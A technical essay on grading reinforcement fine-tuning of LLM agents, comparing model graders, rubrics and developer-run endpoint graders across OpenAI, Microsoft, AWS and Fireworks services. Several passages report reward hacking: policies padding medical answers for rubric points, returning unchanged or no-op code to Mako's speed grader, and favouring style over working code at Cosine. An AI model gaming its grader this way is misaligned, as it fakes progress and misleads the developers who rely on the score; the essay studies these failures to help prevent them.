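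The simplest approach is to ask the grader for one overall score. If it gives most decent replies an 8, training treats the reply that demanded a photograph the same as the best one. Scoring every reply too low by the same amount does no harm, because the offset cancels when the advantage is computed. But the grader scores each reply in a separate call, and if it happens to score one lower than it would have in another call, that rollout's advantage falls.

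A reference answer gives the grader the same point of comparison in every call and saves it from having to produce the right answer itself. But the grader may mark down a good reply for differing from the reference, as a strict code grader does with the split refund.

With a rubric, the grader answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one. AWS recommends pass-or-fail criteria because it finds them more reliable than scales from 1 to 10. Several such verdicts still add up to a graded score, so replies tie less often than with a single verdict. Gunjal and colleagues also tested having the grader read the rubric and pick a single score from 1 to 10, which avoids choosing numerical weights.

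A grader can also compare the rollouts with one another. OpenPipe's RULER shows the whole group to a language model in one call and asks for a score from 0 to 1 for each rollout. OpenPipe argues that comparing answers is easier for a language model than scoring them in isolation, and that GRPO only uses relative scores anyway. A single call also applies the same standard to the whole group. The gaps between the scores affect the advantages, however, so OpenPipe goes too far when it says that only the rankings matter. In its guide, three jokes score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the second joke had scored 0.8, the order would be the same, but the advantages would be 0.84, 0.56 and −1.40.

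Another problem with strict ranking is that some rollout always comes first. In a group of eight with evenly spaced ranks, the top rollout gets an advantage of 1.53 even if all eight refunded the wrong order. RULER's grader can avoid this by giving all eight the same score. A developer can also multiply the ranking score by the result of a code check on the refund, so that every rollout in a group of failures scores zero.

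For open-ended agent tasks such as planning a trip, *ArenaRL* (2026) replaces separate scores with a tournament between rollouts. It argues that when many answers are similarly good, separate scores are noisy and can hide the real differences.

### Results with rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In one comparison, they trained it on about 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others.

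| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Grader's score beside a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by humans | 34.8% |

Giving the grader a reference answer gains about eight points over a plain score, and so does giving it a rubric. A rubric based on a reference answer gains twelve. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method clearly beats grading against a reference, but their table shows a difference of 0.3 points, with no error bars. The results support giving the grader specific information about each question, but it is less clear whether that information has to be a rubric.

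Part of the improvement Gunjal and colleagues report on HealthBench could come from the model learning what its grader scores highly, since HealthBench grades with rubrics and they used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in both training and testing. Their second test, GPQA-Diamond, is less open to this objection because it consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. There, the rubric-trained model beat the one trained on plain scores by up to 7% in relative terms, a much smaller gain than the 31% they report for HealthBench.

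The weights on rubric criteria seem to matter little. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

A developer with 20,000 training questions needs 20,000 rubrics, and in practice a language model writes them. These rubrics can be flawed. One of the published science examples asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer covers only the first part, but the generated rubric has seven criteria, and one of the more heavily weighted ones requires an explanation of immulcifiers. *RubricArmor* (2026)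 proposes repairing defective rubrics before training starts, since most other defences operate during training.

Later studies give rubrics qualified support. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which combining code checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a checklist grader was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies. They also report that reversing the criteria in a set of rubrics cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out did much less damage.

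For agents, the evidence comes mainly from the companies that sell the tools. OpenPipe's *Reinforcement Learning for AI Agents*, a launch note from July 2025, reports that small Qwen 2.5 models trained with RULER beat the best prompted frontier model on all four production tasks tested. They also beat models trained with hand-written reward functions on three of the four, though OpenPipe's guide describes those margins as slight.

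### Medical phrases and contract reviews

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* compares a code grader with two model graders on the same task. The policy, o4-mini, reads a description of a patient and answers a question about the case with a single phrase. OpenAI used 100 cases for training and 100 for testing.

The code grader combined a similarity score with an exact comparison. Its score did not reflect that "gouty arthritis" was nearly right when the reference answer was "gout", and the reward stagnated.

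OpenAI then used GPT-4.1 as the grader, with a rubric that added up points for four kinds of match: 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for a disease in the same family and 0.15 for a partial overlap in wording. Longer answers collected more points, so the policy learned to pad its phrases with synonyms, doses and treatment plans. Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points without any gain in clinical accuracy.

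OpenAI wrote a stricter prompt for the second model grader. The grader had to place each answer in one of six levels of clinical similarity, which determined 90% of the score, and the prompt included seven worked examples. After training, the policy scored about five points higher on the test cases.

Those five points come from the same grader that supplied the reward. Scores from the original code grader improved little, which OpenAI expected because that grader measures wording. OpenAI also checked the graders with another model, o3, instead of medical experts, and says that real projects need experts. Errors in the final prompt suggest why. Its rules subtract 0.05 when an answer omits "acute", but the worked example for "acute pancreatitis" gives "pancreatitis" the full 0.843 instead of 0.793. Another example gives "riboflavin deficiency" 0.825 when the reference is "riboflavin", although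 the first is an illness and the second a vitamin. The prompt also asks the language model to calculate an edit distance between two strings, which a few lines of code would do exactly.

AWS reports a larger commercial case, from April 2026. A legal company wanted a model to read contracts and comment on clauses that conflicted with its guidelines. AWS trained Amazon's Nova 2 Lite with GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the grader. For each comment, the grader gave scores from 1 to 5 for whether it quoted a real problem in the contract, whether the guidelines supported it and whether the recommended action was clear. The reward was the average over all the comments. (The same post recommends pass-or-fail criteria over finer scales.)

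The trained model scored 4.33 out of 5, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A language model gave these scores too. AWS counted only the best comment for each contract and calls the result an upper bound on performance. It says that the model still did well under a modified grading prompt, but gives no figures. The formula also averages scores over only the comments that the model makes, so a model can get full marks for flagging one obvious problem while missing nine others that matter to a lawyer.

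### The price of a call for every rollout

A model grader has to read every rollout. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, that would have meant about 5.3 million grader calls, which would take a month at two calls per second.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, measured the delay on a smaller scale. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, once with rules as the grader and once with GPT-4o. For the smallest model on the GSM8K dataset, one pass through the training data took 435 minutes with rules and 768 with GPT-4o. Across two datasets and all three model sizes, training took 1.7 to 2.2 times as long with the model grader. These figures depend on a simulated limit of two queries per second, and the paper promotes a method that needs no external grader. A developer who can make many calls at once would wait less, and in the contract project AWS prepared capacity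 for 100 at a time.

Running grader calls in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the bill. OpenAI charges for the grader's tokens on top of the training. The number of calls depends on the method. For eight rollouts and a rubric of four criteria, grading each criterion separately takes 32 calls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gets the verdicts on all the criteria from one call per rollout, which would mean eight calls. Comparing every pair of rollouts would take 28. RULER needs one call for the whole group, though OpenPipe recommends groups of no more than eight because larger ones can confuse the grader.

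OpenPipe says that cheaper graders such as Qwen3 32B often work well. AWS recommends running fast code checks first, such as checking the output's format, so that obvious failures never reach the expensive grader. OpenAI suggests doing a small training run before a full one. The small run also shows early whether the policy is exploiting the grader.

### Testing a grader before training

Developers may not notice errors in a grading prompt until the policy has learned from it, so OpenAI tells them to test the grader as they would test a model. They need detailed task prompts, a range of answers from models and experts, and the grade each answer deserves. The grader's scores should put the answers in the same order as experts do.

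For the refund agent, the shop's most experienced staff could rank several replies to each of fifty complaints. The grader's scores should be compared with these rankings separately for each complaint, just as GRPO compares replies to the same prompt. A grader that gives high scores to all replies to simple complaints and low scores to all replies to difficult ones might agree well with the staff overall, yet be useless for training.

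Gunjal and colleagues ran this kind of test on about 3,000 medical prompts. They paired an answer that practitioners had approved with a deliberately worsened version, and counted how often the grader scored the approved one higher. With rubrics, graders of every size did this more often, and small graders improved most. Rubrics written without reference answers helped less.

The test set should also contain awkward cases, such as an empty reply, a reply in another language, or one that promises a refund the agent never made. OpenAI advises adding new ones as developers discover them and fix the prompt. AWS suggests rerunning a permanent set of good and bad examples after every change and scoring the same reply several times to see how much the result varies. It also suggests comparing different grader models and having people review samples throughout training. AWS's *Setting up reward functions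 for Amazon Nova models* adds that the best answer should get a clearly higher score. Small variations between calls are less likely to erase a clear gap.

A small test set may not show whether a grader is accurate enough to improve a policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which graders with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. If a grader is right on 87 of 100 test answers, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 94%, so it could belong to either group.

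OpenAI's customers now have to organise these tests themselves. OpenAI had built its Evals platform for this purpose, but it made existing tests there read-only on 31 October 2026 and scheduled the platform's shutdown for 30 November. Remaining fine-tuning customers can still run a grader on single samples through OpenAI's API, which returns the reward, the number of tokens used, and warnings if the grader refused or its reply was unreadable.

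### Graders that accept too much

Critics mainly object that model graders are too generous. Gupta and Joshi report that one model grader accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers to the MATH-500 mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. On average, a correct answer earns only 0.50 more reward than a wrong one with the model grader, compared with 0.90 more with the rule-based checker.

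Graders make similar mistakes on the open-ended tasks for which people recommend them. This matters because supporters can reply that mathematics problems with an answer key don't need a model grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave several graders answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, with a rubric for each question. They compared the graders' verdicts on individual criteria with the majority vote of three stronger models, which agree with human graders about as well as humans agree with each other.

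| Grader | Wrongly accepted, medicine | Wrongly rejected, medicine | Wrongly accepted, science | Wrongly rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call these false-positive and false-negative rates, but each pair and the rate of agreement add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. The share of unmet criteria that a grader accepts must be higher than its reported false-positive rate. This makes the weak graders, including the GPT-4o-mini grader that Gunjal and colleagues used, look worse than they do in the table.

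The table also shows that stronger graders make far fewer mistakes, which is the best reply to the objection. The choice of grader affected the trained policy as well. On HealthBench, a policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader peaked at 0.293 and then declined, while one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 and was still improving when the run ended. Not all graders lean towards acceptance. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

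Developers can prevent some of the errors by how they word the rubric. In 32.9% of the wrong acceptances that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, the criterion required two things and the grader accepted an answer that met only one. A criterion such as "States the amount and the arrival date" could lead to this mistake, which is a reason to split it in two. In another 21.1%, the grader accepted an answer because it was on the right topic. The proportions of each type of error were almost the same for the weak grader and the strong one, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

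Choosing a newer or larger model does not by itself make grading reliable. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on difficult, disputed rubric criteria in which the balanced accuracy of 18 graders ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. Some graders also accept empty or meaningless replies that contain a certain phrase, and larger graders are not reliably better at rejecting them.

A more accurate grader also cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with the strong grader, graders given the rubric preferred the policy's answers, but graders without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi. The policy had learned to include more of the content listed in the rubrics, but its answers had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

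## The case for grading through the developer's own service

Even an accurate grader with a good rubric can score only what it receives, and a hosted platform's own graders can't look anything up in the developer's systems. Suppose the agent requests a $40 refund on the right order, but the payment system rejects the request because the card has expired. A grader that reads only the request gives the rollout full marks, although the shop's records show that the customer got no refund.

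Supporters of endpoint graders therefore want the platform to request the score from the developer's own service. The service can look up the order, query a test version of the payment system and compare the final records with the shop's rules. Microsoft's guide recommends this approach for graders that need access to the correct answers, and for developers who want to write them in a language other than Python. *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a talk by Zi and Hang of OpenAI's fine-tuning team, also recommends it for sensitive data, specialised tools and complex environments.

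A fact the developer knows before the rollout starts, such as the correct refund amount, doesn't require an endpoint. It can go into the data row, where a Python function can read it. The effects of the agent's actions can't go there because they haven't happened yet. For a single refund, the function can usually compute the effect from the request. For an agent that runs shell commands or has thirty tools, the developer would almost have to rebuild the system inside the grader to find out how the rollout ended.

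An endpoint also lets the developer use graders that the platform doesn't otherwise permit. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a 2025 post, lists several that OpenAI did not allow at the time: human graders, other companies' models, the customer's own fine-tuned models, and programs that mix code with calls to a model. A developer can use almost any of these through an endpoint, because the endpoint only has to return a number.

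OpenAI's service trained models only on single replies until it added tool calls and endpoint graders for agents. *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Hang and Zhou, 2025) describes these additions as the first time OpenAI had let models interact with the outside world during training.

### Microsoft's specification

Microsoft's *Agentic Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the instructions for a private preview with o4-mini and GPT-5, describes how such a service works. The developer gives the platform one kind of web address to call whenever the policy uses a tool, and another to call for a score when the rollout ends.

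The grading request is an HTTP POST, the standard way to send data to a web service. It carries the same `sample` and `item` that a Python grader receives, plus `trace_id`, an identifier that stays the same for all the tool calls in one rollout. The reply contains a single number:

```json
{ "score": 1.0 }
```

The platform can send a secret key with each request to authenticate itself to the service. The preview supports no other form of authentication. The developer can also cap the number of grading requests per second.

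| | Tool calls | Grading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity Microsoft recommends | 50 per second | 50 per second |
| Largest request | 1 MB | 1 MB |
| Longest wait for a reply | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Retries after a server failure | Up to 3 | Up to 3 |
| If the retries fail | Platform discards the rollout | Platform discards the rollout |

These limits are much looser than those of the Python sandbox, but a slow grader needs a lot of capacity. At 50 requests per second, a service that takes one minute to grade a rollout has 3,000 requests open at once. Microsoft notes that the actual rate may be lower, depending on the task.

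### One refund, from tool call to score

In the refund example, the data row contains the customer's message, the order number and the amount due. The platform gives the message to the policy, which generates a tool call to look up the order. The platform sends that call to the shop's tool address with a trace ID, such as `trace_1a2b3c`.

This ID is new to the shop's service, so the service copies a small test database and stores the copy under the ID. It looks up the order in that copy and returns the result, which the platform adds to the policy's context, the text that the policy can read. The policy then reads the refund rules and asks for $25 to go back to the card and $15 to a gift voucher, because the customer paid that way. The service records both refunds in the same copy. Seven other rollouts of the task may be running at the same time, each with its own ID and copy, so refunds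 made in one don't appear in the others.

When the policy has written its reply to the customer, the platform sends the grading request. The service finds the right copy and runs something like this:

```python
def grade(request):
    refunds = databases[request["trace_id"]].refunds
    item = request["item"]
    right_order = all(r.order == item["order"] for r in refunds)
    right_total = sum(r.cents for r in refunds) == item["cents"]
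    return {"score": 1.0 if right_order and right_total else 0.0}
```

The function returns 1 because the two refunds add up to $40 on the right order. The earlier Python grader rejected a split refund because it required exactly one request. A developer could change that grader to allow split refunds, but it would still accept a refund that the payment system had rejected. This function would not, because a rejected refund never reaches the database.

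The service needs the trace ID to match each grading request to its database, because it receives eight requests for the same customer message. Zi and Hang point out that a service can also use the ID to count tool calls and reward rollouts that use fewer. Developers must separately decide what the service should examine, as they must with any grader.

### Failed calls and discarded rollouts

Microsoft's platform discards a rollout if a tool call still fails after the retries, which could affect what the policy learns. If 1% of calls fail this way, the platform discards about 4% of rollouts with four calls and about 18% of rollouts with twenty, so the training data contains too few long rollouts. No published experiment measures the effect on a policy, so the following is an inference from the rule and the arithmetic of GRPO, which Microsoft may or may not use.

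Suppose six of eight rollouts issue a refund straight away and get the amount wrong, while two first check the customer's earlier refunds and get it right. With all eight graded, each success has an advantage of 1.73. If the platform loses both of the longer rollouts, the remaining six have the same score and the policy learns nothing from the task. If it loses only one, the advantage of the other rises to 2.45, which partly makes up for the missing rollout. Tasks that need many steps are therefore likely to lose the most training signal, because short rollouts rarely succeed on them.

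Discarding a rollout when its grading call fails still does less harm than scoring it 0, as OpenAI does when a Python grader crashes. If grading calls often failed on long rollouts, scoring those rollouts 0 would train the policy to stop early.

The rule can also hide the policy's own mistakes. If the policy puts a stray quotation mark in an order number and the lookup tool crashes, the platform treats the crash as a server failure and eventually discards the rollout, so the policy gets no penalty for the bad input. If the tool instead returns an error indicating a bad request (an HTTP code from 400 to 499), Microsoft shows the error message to the policy. It is therefore better for the tool to check its input and return such an error, because the rollout then continues and counts.

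Retries create another problem. A refund tool might record a refund and crash before replying. The platform calls it again, the tool records a second refund, and the grader gives the rollout 0 for paying the customer twice. To prevent this, the tool has to recognise a repeated call and return the first result. The grading service has to do the same, especially if it deletes the test database after scoring.

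### Lambda functions, remote agents and training loops

Other companies divide the work between platform and developer differently.

On Amazon Bedrock, the developer supplies a Lambda function, which is a program that AWS runs on demand. The function receives a list of records, each with an ID, the conversation and any extra data from the training row. It returns a list with the same IDs. For a curt reply with the right refund, the result might be:

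```json
[{
  "id": "kettle-017",
  "aggregate_reward_score": 0.6,
  "metrics_list": [
    {"name": "right_refund", "value": 1.0, "type": "Reward"},
    {"name": "style", "value": 0.2, "type": "Metric"}
  ]
}]
```

The reply from a developer's AWS Lambda function can include component scores beside the total, unlike Microsoft's, so the developer can see which part of the reward is rising. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*, the function can call outside services or ask a language model for a judgement. Even the model grader that customers set up through Bedrock's menus becomes a Lambda function during training. By default, AWS stops a Lambda function after three seconds, which is too short for many model calls, but developers can raise the limit to fifteen minutes. The documented format has no equivalent of Microsoft's trace ID to connect the score with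 earlier tool calls, so it works best when the conversation and the data row are enough to find the relevant records.

On 3 June 2026, AWS added a design for agents to SageMaker, its platform for training models, and announced it in *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization*. In this design, the developer's own agent program runs the rollout. According to AWS's *Preparing your agent*, SageMaker first sends the program a task and a rollout ID. At each step, the program requests the policy's next output from SageMaker, carries out any tool calls itself and adds the results to the conversation. After the last step, it calculates the reward, then sends `CompleteRollout` to end the rollout and `UpdateReward` to report the score.

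The shop could use nearly the same program in training and with real customers. The grading code can also read the program's variables and the test database directly, without matching a trace ID. A developer who doesn't want SageMaker to have access to the program can put a small Lambda function between the two. If the program has no public web address, that function can place tasks in a queue for the program to collect.

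A third approach removes the grading interface. Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, now has customers calculate the reward for each sample in their own rollout code on its Training API. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker is similar because the developer writes the training loop. AWS also lets SageMaker customers write their own loop if they want a custom algorithm. The reward is then a value in the developer's program, so the developer can decide whether to repeat a failed rollout, score it 0 or drop its group, and no longer has to accept Microsoft's rule. But the developer must also make decisions that a hosted service would otherwise make, including the group size and how to calculate advantages.

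| Design | Who runs the rollout | How the reward reaches the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft endpoint grader | Platform, which calls the developer's tools | Reply to a grading request |
| Bedrock Lambda function | Platform | Reply from the function |
| SageMaker multi-turn training | Developer's agent, which calls the policy | `UpdateReward` message |
| Developer's own training loop | Developer's code | Value in the loop |

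### What OpenAI's customers reported

The best-known results come from the two talks by OpenAI staff. OpenAI chose the cases, and both talks promoted the product; Hang and Zhou ended theirs by telling listeners to contact their account director.

Zi and Hang first described a test that OpenAI ran on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from financial reports. The model normally receives the right report with each question, but OpenAI made it find the report among about 2,800 documents with at most ten tool calls. After about 50 training steps, the average reward on the validation questions rose from 0.53 to 0.65, and the model used fewer tool calls and less reasoning. The tools ran on developer-style endpoints, but a model grader gave the scores because it tolerated differences in units and formatting. The test therefore supports training with external tools but offers no evidence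 about endpoint graders.

The customers' results are harder to compare:

| Customer | Agent's task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Choose which files to edit | 5 points better with about 100 examples, 10 with about 1,000 |
| Qodo | Answer questions about large codebases | Recall of relevant facts up from 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Cosine | Write code using about 30 tools | State of the art on several benchmarks |
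| Mako | Write fast programs for graphics chips | 72% better than the state of the art |
| Ambience | Pick one of 70,000 medical billing codes | F1 up 5 points, responses 18% faster |
| Genspark | Make presentations | 88% improvement on very bad cases |
| Rogo | Analyse financial questions with citations | 21% improvement in attribution to evidence |

Only Qodo's result comes with a starting score. F1 falls when the agent includes something wrong or leaves out something right. Cognition used it as the reward, so an agent that picks one right file and one wrong file gets 0.5 when the correct answer has two files. The speakers didn't say whether Cognition's 5 and 10 points were also measured in F1. They also didn't name the system that Mako's agent beat by 72%. Training accounts for only part of that figure, because it comes from generating three programs and keeping the best.

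Several of the companies also reported faster agents. Cognition's agent took eight to ten steps before training and four afterward, mainly because it learned to make many tool calls at once. Qodo's agent had occasionally made more than 15 tool calls for one question, but after training it made two to four for most questions. Some of Cosine's rollouts had run to more than 100 messages, and such long runs largely disappeared after training.

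Two cases show why a developer might need its own infrastructure. Cognition gave each rollout a separate virtual machine, which held the code, carried out the tool calls and graded the answer. On a shared machine, a shell command in one rollout could have changed the files in another. Mako had to measure how fast its programs ran on GPUs, which a sandbox with one CPU core can't do. The need is less obvious in other cases, such as Ambience's, where the agent produces a billing code that a platform's own code grader could compare with the right one.

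These companies still faced reward hacking when they used their own graders. Mako trained GPT-5 on about 100 tasks, each of which was to write a faster version of a program that used PyTorch, a machine learning library. Early in training, the policy learned to return the original PyTorch code, or programs that did nothing or returned their input unchanged. Mako's engineers read the rollouts and found seven kinds of cheating. They added a language model that gave 0 to any rollout with one of the seven, and a program that checked that the new code existed and ran. Only rollouts that passed these checks could earn reward for correctness and speed.

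Cosine's grader first gave partial credit for attempts, so the policy improved its coding style and tone instead of producing working code. Cosine changed the grader to give nothing unless the code passed its tests. A language model then judged style, and the policy could earn extra reward for checking its own work. Because so many rollouts now scored 0, Cosine had to use larger batches and more computing power to get enough successes to learn from.

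The cases are decent evidence that training agents with a company's own tools can work, sometimes with few examples, but they are weak evidence for endpoint graders. None of the companies reported training the same agent with the same tools and a grader that ran on the platform. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the grader's access to private systems.

### Which services remain

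OpenAI has since shut most customers out of the service that produced these results. It closed the service to newcomers in May 2026, and on 2 July it cut off organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The rest can't start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. The software company Tessl links the decision to the idea that frontier models reduce the need for fine-tuning.

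Reinforcement fine-tuning may have ended before OpenAI's official end date for training. A customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, noted that o4-mini was the only model available for it. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini's shutdown for 23 October 2026, more than two months before that date. A fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model, so the shutdown also covers every model that customers trained from o4-mini.

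Microsoft sells the same two base models on a different timetable. In May 2026, it moved GPT-5 reinforcement fine-tuning out of preview and added service guarantees, but customers still need an invitation (Microsoft, 2026). Its June guide still listed endpoint graders as a private preview. The dates below are the companies' plans, taken from OpenAI's deprecation page and Microsoft's June 2026 retirement schedule.

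| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini retires | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2026 |
| Training on o4-mini ends for existing customers | With the base model | No earlier than 16 April 2027 |
| Models trained from o4-mini retire | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2027 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025 version) retires | 11 December 2026 | 6 February 2027 |

Under Microsoft's schedule, customers who had not already fine-tuned o4-mini lost the chance when the base model retired in October. These customers can now fine-tune only GPT-5, and only if Microsoft invites them. GPT-5 is due to retire in two months. Microsoft's schedule for fine-tuned models doesn't list GPT-5, so it doesn't show customers how long a model they train now would stay available. Microsoft's general rule is that training on a model continues at least until the base model retires.

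Fireworks changed its service more abruptly. It used to offer remote rollouts, in which its platform sent a task to the customer's service, tracked the agent's progress through Fireworks' own logging system, and scored the full record with the customer's grading code. Fireworks shut down the logging system on 28 October 2026, which broke remote rollouts that relied on it. It has since removed managed reinforcement fine-tuning, along with its hosted graders, and marked unfinished jobs as failed. Models customers had already trained still work.

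AWS has instead been expanding its reinforcement fine-tuning service. Two months before it launched multi-turn training, it added 12 open-weight models to SageMaker's reinforcement fine-tuning, from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Customers can keep the weights of the models they train on SageMaker, so they can continue using a trained model after a vendor retires the original. For a developer who has spent months building a grader and test systems, keeping the model may matter more than the details of the grading protocol.

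### Security, uptime and the quality of the score

A developer who runs the grader also has to protect it. OpenAI's design required the tools to have addresses on the public internet. Anyone who obtains the key can call the shop's tools, so the key should give access only to the test systems.

The policy is another risk because it tries many things early in training, some of them bad. Microsoft's sample list of tools includes `delete_by_id`, and connecting that to live customer records would be a serious mistake. So would connecting a refund tool that moves real money. Hang said that some customers use mock tools, which return made-up results. He thought these worked well for teaching a policy to write valid tool calls, but poorly for teaching it to reason about the results, for example when searching a knowledge base. A test copy of the shop's database avoids some of that problem if its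 records resemble real ones.

Endpoint graders also protect private data only partly. The database and the grading code stay with the developer, and the correct answers can too, if the developer leaves them out of the data row. But every tool result goes into the policy's context, which the platform processes. If the refund agent looks up a customer's address, the address leaves the shop's servers. SageMaker's design has the same limitation, because the developer's program has to send the conversation to AWS to get the policy's next output. If data must never leave the company, the developer has to keep it out of the tool results or replace it with fake values.

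Many developers will underestimate the work of keeping a grading service running, because training traffic is very different from the traffic of a few staff testing an agent. In its April guidance, Microsoft told customers to set timeouts and rate limits, record delays and errors, and plan retries carefully so that slow calls don't trigger too many repeated ones. According to a copy of Microsoft's fine-tuning instructions for coding agents, a tool server with too little capacity can leave a job stuck in its final evaluation. Before it closed its remote service, Fireworks gave customers a checklist that included encryption, authentication, monitoring, automatic scaling and enough guaranteed uptime for the whole run.

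Microsoft normally pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when its cost reaches $5,000, but according to the preview instructions, it doesn't do this for jobs in the preview. GPT-5 training was free during the preview, so the risk of runaway costs fell mainly on customers training o4-mini or paying for model graders.

Grading through the developer's own service doesn't make the score any better. An endpoint is only a place to run a grader, so its scores aren't necessarily deterministic, even though Microsoft groups endpoint graders with string checks and Python code as deterministic. If the shop's service uses a language model to rate the reply, the score can change from one call to the next. If the service queries live stock levels or an engineer updates its code during the run, the same rollout can get different scores at different times. The platform receives only a number, so it can't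 detect these changes. The developer has to freeze the test data and the code, or at least log which version produced each score.

For the refund agent, the shop could sensibly start with a Python grader that checks the requested refunds against the correct amount in the data row. It would need an endpoint once it found rollouts where the requests looked right but the resulting records were wrong, or once the agent had too many tools for the function to handle. The shop could find such rollouts before training by running the agent on a few dozen test complaints and comparing the Python scores with the final database.

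If the shop builds the service, it can keep most of the code when the base model changes. Hang told customers that their tools and graders should stay the same while they swap in a new model. The shop can also change vendors without rewriting the code that judges a refund, if that code is separate from the code that handles Microsoft's or AWS's message format. With that separation, the customers that OpenAI and Fireworks cut off in 2026 would have to rewrite only the message handling.

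## Whether to grade an agent's result, its steps or the state it leaves

The developer must choose what the grader examines, whoever runs it. After the agent has dealt with the cracked kettle, the shop can grade its final message to the customer, its sequence of tool calls, or the resulting state of the shop's records. The type of grader limits this choice, because a platform's own graders cannot query the records. Disagreements about which grader to use are therefore often about which of these three matters.

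Each object lets some bad rollouts through and blocks some good ones:

| What the grader examines | A bad rollout that it accepts | A good rollout that it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Final message | The agent writes "We have refunded $40" but never issued a refund | The agent refunds $40 and writes "You'll have your money by Friday", but the grader looks for the amount |
| Tool calls | The agent looks up the order and the rules, then refunds the $60 that the customer demanded instead of the $40 paid | The agent finds the order by e-mail address, but the grader expects a search by order number |
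| Records afterwards | The agent refunds $40 without reading the rules and happens to be right | The agent refunds $40 and adds a harmless note to the order, but the grader requires an exact match |

A better check can fix some of these errors. A step grader can compare the amount as well as the order of the calls, and a state grader can ignore notes. Other errors come from the choice of what to grade. Reading the rules doesn't change the records, so checking the records can't show whether the agent read the rules. The records are also ambiguous when the agent should leave them unchanged. If the customer bought the kettle forty days ago, a correct refusal leaves the same records as a crash on the agent's first step.

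### What one score can teach about many steps

Grading only the message or the final records produces one score for the whole rollout. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate software by clicking and typing, describes the usual case as a single reward of 1 or 0 after 50 to 200 steps. The policy then has to learn which of those steps helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

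GRPO gives every step in a rollout the same advantage, so it can separate useful steps from useless ones only by comparing rollouts. When four of eight refund rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −1. If the agent reads the rules in all four successes and two of the failures, the advantages for that step add up to 4 − 2 = 2, and the agent learns to read them more often. If a pointless search occurs in two successes and two failures, its advantages add up to 0.

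But if the pointless search happens to occur in three successes and one failure, its total is also 2, and this group can't be used to distinguish it from reading the rules. Over many groups the coincidences cancel out, while reading the rules continues to help. A long rollout contains more steps that can coincide with success, so training needs more rollouts to identify which steps help.

Developers can shorten this process by scoring individual steps. AWS's *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* describes an option to report a reward for each turn, which SageMaker uses to compute per-turn advantages. The developer then has to know which turns deserve a reward, and the policy can exploit any mistake in that judgement.

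### Partial credit, required steps and penalties

AWS used partial credit on SOP-Bench, a benchmark in which agents follow written business procedures. In one task, the agent inspects an aircraft and reports six fields. The benchmark gives 1 if all six are right and 0 otherwise, but AWS's training reward was mainly the share of correct fields, so five out of six scored about 0.83. After training, success under the benchmark's all-or-nothing rule rose by 13 percent.

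This reward also gives credit for guessing. In AWS's published example of a correct answer, five fields are "success" and the sixth is "true". An agent that filled in those values without inspecting anything would still get five fields right on an aircraft with one fault. AWS kept the strict score as a separate test, which shows whether the extra reward comes from complete answers. That test also revealed a different mistake. In one run, the reward accepted a looser output format than the benchmark did, so the policy learned to leave out a tag the benchmark required, and its benchmark score fell as its reward rose.

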